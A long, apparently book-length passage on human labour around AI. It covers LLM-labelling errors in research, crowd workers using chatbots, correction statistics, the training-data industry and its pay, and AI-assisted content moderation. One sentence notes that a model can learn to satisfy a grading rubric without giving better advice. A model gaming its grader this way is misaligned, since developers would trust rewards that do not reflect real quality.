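Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and the smallest models for half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology and framing with some models.

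The paper's title is a play on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. Here the researcher would try one model or prompt after another. With only the models they tested and a handful of reworded prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of the real effects.

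The errors behind the 31 per cent figure were most common, at close to 70 per cent, for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second team of human labellers might overturn many of those results as well. For honest researchers, the wording of prompts also matters less than the deliberate cases suggest. It explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk, while the task explained 21 per cent. But the risk was not correlated with how well people agreed on a task, so researchers can't assume they are safe because a category seems clear. Of 93 papers on using language models as labellers, 85 recommended it, and 48 of those ignored validation.

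The best protection against false effects was a small number of human labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10 per cent. Mixing human and machine labels without a statistical correction gave a rate of 30 to 40 per cent. Corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate, but they could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

### Are the human labels still human?

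These safeguards assume that the people hired to label do the labelling themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the Swiss estimate that complicates the story of the marketplace's closure. They paid workers a dollar to condense a medical research abstract to about 100 words. To detect machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT.

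The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as machine-written when the threshold was a probability above 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) when it was 98 per cent. Keystroke records gave some support, because five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything and the classifier labelled all five as human. With so few summaries, though, the true share written by machine could have been anywhere from about 20 to 61 per cent. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose a task that was laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the result doesn't carry over to choosing a category from a list.

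A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put model use at around 30 per cent. Asking workers not to use models, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But workers asked not to use a model wrote summaries with less of the essential information. Model-assisted summaries were good but more alike, which is a problem for anyone studying how people write.

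Since then, estimates have ranged from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent, partly because researchers count different things. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which nearly a third of about 800 users of the research platform Prolific admitted using a model for some of their survey answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked at behaviour within a single survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open-ended question, and people who said they had used AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

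The pasted answers had a recognisable style. Asked "What's the shape of a red ball?", most suspected model users wrote some form of "sphere", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". When the survey blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected model use fell, but 29 per cent of the answers were useless, such as "traffic jam" for a question about data policy.

Software may now be taking whole surveys without a person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that found signs of this in under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that such infiltration was possible, objected that outsiders could not check the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent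 responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Rates differ widely between platforms, and no one has a reliable overall figure.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers about crowd workers' use of language models. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model wrote. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed such answers. Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually a warning or a question to catch inattentive workers. Afterwards 57 per cent excluded the suspect answers, while 14 per cent kept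 them without special treatment. The survey probably overstates the problem somewhat, since researchers who had met it were more likely to respond.

The signs that researchers rely on to detect model use are weak. Nearly two thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast completion as a signal, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using models were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else. A filter based on speed may mostly remove careless people. Respondents also disagreed about how much model use matters. Only 12 per cent said it was never acceptable, and about half accepted it for some purposes, most often for polishing grammar.

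### How few human labels are enough

Genuine human labels are expensive and hard to verify, so it helps to know how few a study needs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised a way to combine a small number of them with a large number of machine labels. The result is valid however the model works and however good it is. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the posts on a site are abusive:

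1. The model labels all the posts, 1 for abusive and 0 for not.
2. People label a small random sample of posts by hand.
3. For each post in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human one. The average of these differences is the model's average error.
4. The researcher adds that average error to the model's overall average.

For an average, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies with limited data, gives the estimator as:

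θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

N is the number of machine-labelled posts, n the number of hand-labelled ones, f(X) the model's label for a post, and Y the human label. Say the model labels 100,000 posts and marks 33 per cent as abusive. People then label 500 posts and find that the model wrongly marked 20 of them as abusive and missed abuse in 5. The average correction is (5 − 20) ÷ 500, or minus 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 30 per cent.

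The uncertainty has two sources, the machine-labelled posts and the hand-labelled sample. If the two sets are independent, their variances add:

variance of θ̂ = Var(f) ÷ N + Var(Y − f) ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of this. With 100,000 machine labels, the first term is about 0.000002. The second is 0.049 ÷ 500, or about 0.0001, so the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

Using hand labels alone would take far more work. A yes-or-no label that applies to 30 per cent of texts has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so getting a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 0.21 ÷ 0.01² = 2,100 hand labels. With a very large machine-labelled set, the variance of the model's errors replaces the 0.21 in this calculation. That variance equals the model's error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common.

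| Method | Variance | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0.21 | 2,100 |
| Model wrong on 30% of posts | 0.30 | 3,000 |
| Model wrong on 5% of posts | 0.05 | 500 |
| Model wrong on 1% of posts | 0.01 | 100 |

A poor model is therefore worse than no model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which gives the original method. For the model that is wrong on 30 per cent of posts, the best weight is about 0.29, and the researcher needs about 1,930 hand labels, slightly fewer than without the model.

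The correction fails if the people secretly use the same model. Suppose a third of the 500 hand labels were copied from it. Those labels would match the model's exactly, so the average error would come out at minus 2 points instead of minus 3, and the estimate at 31 per cent. The standard error would also shrink to about 0.8 points, making the worse estimate look more precise. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one lab found evidence of model use in up to 45 per cent of submissions, including the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", though most copied answers will be harder to spot.

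The method also corrects only the total. In the example the model is wrong on 5 per cent of posts, so about 5,000 of the 100,000 keep the wrong label. A corrected total is enough for a researcher measuring how common abuse is, but it doesn't help a user whose harmless post the model has marked as abusive.

When people need only a total, the amount of human work no longer depends on volume. The same 500 labels are enough for 100,000 posts or 100 million, whereas the number of Uber's photo checks grows with its pickups. Human work depends on how many questions people ask and how often the answers go out of date. A company that tracks 20 kinds of abuse in 10 languages every month, with 500 labels for each, needs 1.2 million labels a year. A better model that needs only 100 labels for each would cut this to 240,000, but tracking five times as many things would bring it back to 1.2 million.

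After drift, people have to label a new sample. The variance of a model's errors may rise from 0.01 to 0.05 when slang changes, which raises the required sample from 100 texts back to 500. Researchers can't detect this from the machine labels alone, because the model labels the new slang as readily as the old. When human judgement defines the right answer, people have to keep labelling small samples, even in months when nothing turns out to have changed.

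## Making training data for AI

A few hundred human labels can be enough to estimate how common abuse is on a website, but a company that trains models may want millions, and it wants different kinds as the models improve. The work of making training data has gone through three stages since 2007. People first labelled pictures, then ranked and filtered chatbots' answers, and now write problems, marking schemes and simulated workplaces for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. If closing one gap in what machines can do does open another, it should be visible in this history.

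### Labelling pictures

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues started ImageNet in 2007 because they thought image-recognition programs needed far more examples to learn from. They took thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded candidate pictures for each from search engines. Workers on Mechanical Turk then read a definition, looked at a grid of pictures and clicked the ones that matched. More workers voted on each picture in categories that were harder to agree on, such as Burmese cats, than in easier ones, such as cats. By 2010 about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had helped to sort 14 million pictures into some 22,000 categories. The workers needed no qualifications and earned Mechanical Turk's rates.

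That job ended when the collection was big enough, and models trained on it learned to do the sorting. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program failed on a picture if the right category was not among its five guesses. The best entry failed on 28 per cent of pictures in 2010 and on about 2 per cent in 2017, the contest's last year. A researcher who practised the task by hand failed on about 5 per cent.

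A driverless car also has to locate pedestrians in the picture, so the next customers wanted people to outline objects in driving footage. Labellers trained these cars to recognise pedestrians, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP.

Researchers at Meta recorded how software took over the work of outlining objects in ordinary photographs. For a model called Segment Anything, which they released in 2023, labellers first outlined objects with the model's help while the team kept retraining it on their work. The average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. The labellers then worked only on objects the model had missed, and because these were harder, the average rose back to 34 seconds. After that the model worked alone. It made 99 per cent of the 1.1 billion outlines in the finished collection, and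 people had helped with about 10 million. The hard cases took people longer, as would be expected once software handled the easy ones, but in this project the team then stopped needing people for them.

### Ranking and filtering chatbots' answers

A model that has only learned to predict text may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn such a model into an assistant, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, some through the data firm Scale AI. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, then ranked the model's answers. OpenAI published the method in 2022.

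An example from tax work shows how a ranking becomes a training signal. *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 simulated tax jobs from Surge AI, another large data firm, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually leave up to $250,000 of the gain untaxed if they lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale, and Anna qualifies on both dates. An AI agent worked this out correctly but did not tell her that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale runs late.

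Suppose a rater compares two answers. Answer A is friendly and tells Anna that either date is fine. Answer B is drier and adds the deadline. The rater picks B. To use that choice, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person will prefer. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The reward model gives each answer a score. Say it starts with 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, because earlier raters liked friendly answers.
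2. The gap between the scores gives a prediction: P(B preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.0 − 0.5)) = 0.38.
3. The rater chose B, so the prediction fell short by 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Training raises B's score and lowers A's by that shortfall times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, B rises to 0.81 and A falls to 0.69.
4. The reward model now gives B a 53 per cent chance of winning.

Training changes the reward model's internal weights, which raises the scores of answers similar to B as well as B itself. The developer then has the chatbot answer thousands of questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Through this process, about 40 people could influence answers to questions they never saw.

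The rater's choice doesn't include a reason, though, so the reward model can't learn from one comparison whether the rater chose B because of the deadline or because B was longer. Raters also differ in their choices, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. A rater who knew nothing about tax might well have preferred A.

Developers also needed software to block the worst text. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages, some describing sexual abuse and violence, to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Nairobi labelled them to train a filter. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, of which the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Like content moderation, the work distressed some of the people who did it. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

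Google also used outside firms. Raters at GlobalLogic, many of whom had advanced degrees, checked and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic paid the expert raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22 for the same work. GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 raters the month before. Wired also saw documents suggesting that the company was using the raters to train a system that would do the rating automatically.

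### Rubrics and simulated workplaces

Training on rankings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was the exception because, unlike a financial analysis, code can be run to check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what counts as good work in their fields.

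The article follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and an AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her for Mercor, a firm founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to make training data. She then joined several hundred people writing requests a user might make. For each request they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal, which took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client".

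Such a list is called a rubric. One for Anna's question might look like this, again with invented points:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Anna qualifies on both dates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the $250,000 limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warns that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains that the date decides which year's tax return the sale goes on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
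| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The rubric includes the reasons that a ranking leaves out, and it applies an expert's knowledge to answers that no expert reads. A model can check each answer against one criterion at a time, so the developer can use the same rubric on every attempt. If a tax adviser spends four hours on Anna's question and the model being trained tries it 10,000 times, each attempt uses about 1.5 seconds of the adviser's time. People ranking 10,000 pairs of answers at two minutes a pair would need 333 hours. As with the corrected estimates in text labelling, the amount of human work now depends on the number of questions rather than the number of answers.

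A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and a model can learn to satisfy it without giving better advice, for example by mentioning every deadline in the tax code.

Some training tasks put an AI agent in a simulated workplace instead of asking it a single question. Surge AI's tax jobs come with 1,789 files, some of which contradict each other, and the agent has to work out what needs doing. Mercor went further by buying Deeptune, a firm that had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications so that agents could practise in them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained this in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026).

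Mercor argues that much of this work is still to come. Its *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 923 occupations made up of 18,797 tasks, and finds that AI tests cover 208 of the occupations and 924 of the tasks (about 5 per cent). Mercor sells such tests. The map leaves out private tests and those that models have already mastered, so a task with no test on the map may be one that nobody has published a test for, one whose test models passed long ago, or one that models would fail.

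### What the firms earn and what they pay

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a financial document from Mercor that the technology news site The Information saw in July 2026. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and 91 per cent of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

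Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, is growing at a similar pace. Its annualised revenue from AI training (roughly its current monthly revenue times twelve) is close to $1 billion, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Scale AI is aiming for more than $1 billion in 2026. Investors valued Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The article calls professionals training AI the one clear example of "new work" that AI has created.

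Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, about one in 170 of that network, more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at Katya's advertised rate of $45 an hour. Some advertised rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. But an advertised rate lasts only as long as the project, so it is a poor guide to what someone earns in a year.

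According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), workers include professionals who have lost their jobs, writers without enough work, employees earning extra money in the evenings and new graduates with advanced degrees. Several of these groups would have better options in a stronger job market, so firms may have to pay more if hiring recovers.

| Stage | What people do | Who does it | Pay | How it ended |
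|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Sort and outline | Anyone with a computer | Usually cents a picture | Collections filled up and models learned the task |
| Chatbot answers | Rank, rewrite, filter | Generalists, some graduates | Under $2 an hour in Nairobi, $15 to $32 in the US | Still going, but developers now prefer specialists and automatic rating |
| Expert work | Write problems, rubrics and simulated workplaces | Professionals | $45 to $400 an hour in advertisements | Growing in 2026 |

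### How the jobs end

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a clear move from generalists to experts in September 2025. It dismissed about 500 of the 1,500 people on its data team, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. It emailed them that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". They lost access to its systems at once and were paid until their contracts ended or 30 November, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). At the same time, xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance tenfold.

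Other jobs ended for reasons that had less to do with skill. Sama planned to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that by November Sama was closing down and selling its assets, and that it blamed lawsuits.

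After Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025, several clients that compete with Meta paused their orders, and Scale cut about 14 per cent of its staff. Scale has since turned towards large companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets its hiring of a chief executive from Google's cloud business in July 2026 as part of that shift. In December it dismissed dozens more people from the team that serves AI laboratories. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, links the cuts to laboratories doing more of the work themselves and wanting more specialised evaluation.

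Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. She then accepted a job marking chatbot conversations for Mercor, with an introductory call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after the offer.

### Conditions

Most evidence on the conditions of data work comes from small studies and testimony, which show what happens better than how often it happens. The largest survey cited here is the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The union's affiliate, the Alphabet Workers Union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year for someone who works every week. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance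 from their employer.

Two thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for that time. A worker on the median wage and hours who waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns $11.76 an hour. Most workers (87 per cent) regularly got tasks they had not had enough training for, which should also worry the companies that buy the labels. And 36 per cent believed they were training AI to replace them in their own jobs. A union and a campaign group ran the survey, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

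In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results, instead of being interviewed by outside researchers. Its organisers include the sociologist Milagros Miceli, and about fifteen workers took part when it started in 2024. One contributor, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day in Kenya labelling pornography frame by frame. He then went on to a second job that was ghost work in the strict sense, playing AI sex bots in conversations with real customers.

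Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose members often earn a few dollars a day. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), reported from Nairobi, says the association wants better pay, mental health care and benefits, and an end to strict secrecy agreements. The association is a campaign and has no survey sample, but the secrecy agreements help explain why good samples are hard to get.

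Julián Posada, a sociologist and information scientist at Yale University, studied data work in Venezuela for his book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026. He explains in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) that the idea came from a colleague, Florian Schmidt, who had noticed unexpectedly heavy web traffic from Venezuela to data-work platforms. Posada speaks Spanish and planned to visit, but the pandemic forced him to do all his research online from 2020. He argues that platforms profit from economic crisis, since Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important workers while their economy was collapsing. He also sees the same terms of work spreading to doctors and lawyers. Katya's weekend supports his point about insecurity, though a lawyer who can earn $400 an hour is in a very different position from a labeller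 with no other income. His online research probably missed workers with the worst internet connections.

### Substitutes for human data

A developer can have another model compare Anna's two answers in place of the rater, and the arithmetic stays the same. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. A Google team reported in 2023 that human judges rated summaries from a model trained on AI feedback about as highly as summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much. People still have to choose the principles, and the tests for letting a model stand in for a labeller still apply, but writing a list of principles takes far less work than making a hundred thousand rankings.

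Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models, but they don't want to pay contractors to submit it. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors for OpenAI have been checking for AI-written submissions, and several contractors lost their jobs over them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

Automatically checked tasks remove the most human work, because nobody has to mark the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length largely from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The checks can be wrong, though. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that software developers vetted for OpenAI in 2024. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that OpenAI has since stopped using the set,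 after finding serious faults in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems it re-examined. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower. Even with automatic checking, people had to write the tests, vet them and then find the faults that the vetting had missed.

Another source is work that people were doing anyway. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese AI companies pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of one user's path through an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a task at work. One founder with a profitable application was advised to give up on products and sell data. The people recorded may earn nothing extra, which is close to what Casilli means by digital labour. Buyers now measure how much each purchase improves a model, and they blacklist suppliers of messy data.

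### Renewal or a series of short jobs

New data work may keep appearing as models improve, requiring more skill each time. Foody holds that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, and some economists have a formal model in which demand for human data lasts. Revenue supports this view so far, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants to sell to Chinese developers. Data work may instead be a series of short jobs, each ending when the model has learned what the workers know.

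Both readings can be right, because one is about the trade and the other is about the workers. New kinds of work have twice replaced the old, but most of the people who sorted pictures could not have written a tax rubric. Advances in AI explain only some of the lost work. Models did learn to sort pictures, and xAI's dismissals suggest that generalists had less left to teach. But Sama lost a client and blamed lawsuits, Scale's clients did not want to buy from a company that Meta half owned, and Katya never heard why her project stopped. Some of the workers' insecurity comes from how AI companies buy data, and would exist even if models learned nothing.

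Mercor's figures are the best available clue to whether the amount of human work is growing. The company reported paying over $1.5 million a day to about 30,000 contractors in October 2025, and over $4 million a day to the same number in August 2026. If both reports are right, average daily pay rose from about $50 to about $133 per contractor while the workforce stayed the same size. Higher rates or longer hours could explain the increase, or the company may have repeated an old headcount. Mercor also forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, will rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. Contractors would then get at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from about 67, so revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same.

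Experts can teach a model only the things it can't already do better than they can, and there are fewer of those each year. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, given its systems, policies and standards. A model needs to learn the general task only once, but company practices vary and change over time, so demand for teaching them is more likely to last. However, a company's own staff already know its practices, and an agent may be able to learn them from the staff's files and corrections, without anyone hiring a contractor to write them down.

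## Content moderation

Content moderators also work with rules that differ between companies and change over time. Joan, a worker in Gray and Suri's book, sorted pictures that users of sites such as Twitter and Match.com had flagged as offensive, because filters could not always tell a thumb from a penis. She earned about $40 for a ten-hour day of such tasks. Gray said in 2021 that AI falls short in moderation without people in the loop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We’ll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*. Five years later, Meta and TikTok are handing much of the reviewing to AI and cutting the jobs of people who did it.

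### From rule to appeal

If someone comments "you're dead on Saturday" under a photograph, it could be a joke between rival footballers or a threat from a former partner. The platform's written rules ban threats of violence, so a person or a program has to decide whether the comment breaks them.

Software does the first checks. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast to be human. Matching compares a post with material that Meta has already judged to break a rule, and usually removes copies. AI models assess posts that match nothing, and may remove them, show them to fewer people, leave them alone or send them to a human reviewer.

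A model that sorts posts this way is a classifier, and it gives each post a score from 0 to 1. A platform might, for example, remove anything above 0.98, leave up anything below 0.5, and queue the rest for people to review. If the comment scores 0.7, it goes to a person. The score ranks posts by how suspicious they look but isn't a probability, so most posts that score 0.7 may be harmless.

Meta's software orders the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A reviewer then reads the comment, perhaps with a tool that highlights slurs used in the region, and decides whether it breaks a rule, probably without knowing whether the writer plays football.

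If a moderator removes a post, its writer can appeal to the platform. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also requires the platform to explain the removal and disclose whether it used automation. A writer who loses the appeal can go to an independent out-of-court body. Users of Facebook and Instagram can also try the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up, but it takes very few cases.

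### Why people get the middle

Because rule-breaking posts are rare, even a good classifier is wrong most of the time when it flags a post. Suppose people post 10 million times a day and 10,000 of those posts (0.1 per cent) break a rule. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 9,500 posts correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be right.

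The result depends heavily on the base rate, here 0.1 per cent. TikTok removed about 0.5 per cent of uploads worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. At that rate, about 32 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct, still far too few to justify removing everything it flags.

A platform can raise the threshold until almost every flag is right, but then it misses more. Suppose that at the higher threshold the classifier catches 6,000 of the 10,000 and wrongly flags only 200 harmless posts. With both thresholds in place, a day's posts divide like this:

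| | Posts that break a rule | Harmless posts | Share that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 6,000 | 200 | 97% |
| Sent to a person | 3,500 | 99,700 | 3% |
| Left up | 500 | 9,890,100 | 0.005% |

People review the posts in the middle band because removing them all would delete 99,700 harmless posts a day, and keeping them all would leave 3,500 violations online. At 30 seconds a post, the review takes 860 hours a day, the work of about 108 people on eight-hour shifts.

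Because harmless posts far outnumber violating ones, human reviewers could also remove more posts wrongly than rightly. If each reviewer judged 95 per cent of posts correctly, they would rightly remove 3,325 posts and wrongly remove 4,985. Real reviewers do better than this on harmless posts, most of which are obviously harmless, but this calculation shows why a platform that uses people still needs appeals.

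A better classifier leaves far fewer posts for people to review. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless posts instead of 1 per cent, and nothing else changed, the queue would fall from 103,200 posts to 13,290. Having a language model read the queue first also leaves people fewer posts, and Meta and TikTok have been moving towards this.

### How much software removes

The table shows how far this has gone at TikTok worldwide, using figures from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and IT-Online.

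| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Other removals | Later reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 164 million (87%) | 25 million | 7.4 million (3.9%) |
| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87%) | 22.7 million | 8.4 million (4.8%) |
| January to March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (97%) | 6.0 million | 8.8 million (4.8%) |

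Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them by automation. Non-automated removals fell by nearly three quarters between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. Such a sudden drop suggests that TikTok either handed a whole block of work to software at once or changed what it counts as automated.

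The share of removed videos that TikTok reinstated stayed at 4.8 per cent as software replaced human moderators. If the software had been much worse than the moderators, that share should have risen. But reinstatements only reflect mistakes that somebody noticed, and they leave out harmful videos that TikTok never removed.

Meta breaks Facebook's figures down by rule, which makes them more useful for the last-mile argument. In the first half of 2025, software made 81 per cent of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU.

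| Rule | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.4 million | 77% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Bullying and incitement made up 9 per cent of the removals but 40 per cent of those that software did not make. Nudity is visible in the picture, but whether "you're dead on Saturday" is a threat depends on who wrote it to whom. Gray and Suri would predict this difference. Part of it, though, comes from Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop searching automatically for less severe violations and wait for users to report them, so software's low share of bullying removals doesn't measure what the software could have done.

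### Posts, language and rules all move

A classifier learns from past decisions, and three things can make those decisions out of date.

News events bring new phrases into posts, and some users change their spelling on purpose. On TikTok, people who thought the software would suppress videos mentioning suicide began to write "unalive", and "seggs" replaced "sex". Drug sellers use emoji in place of drug names. These deliberate changes are harder to handle than ordinary changes in slang, because a filter that catches one spelling gives people a reason to invent another. Much of this evasion is innocent, since someone writing about losing a friend has the same reason to write "unalive" as someone encouraging self-harm.

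Language varies between groups. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The bias came from the people who labelled the data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

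Reclaimed slurs are hard for both people and software to moderate. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2022, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture had posted a list of insulting Arabic words, with an explanation that the aim was to take away their power. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed the unchanged post again when another user reported it, and restored it a second time after further review. Both removals were mistakes, because Meta's rule already allowed people to use slurs in this way.

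Moderation rules also change. In January 2025 Meta announced its biggest changes to moderation since the aftermath of the 2016 US election, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and narrowed its hate-speech rule, so that users could, for example, call gay people mentally ill. A post correctly removed in December could be allowed in January, so some of the stored moderation decisions immediately became wrong as training examples.

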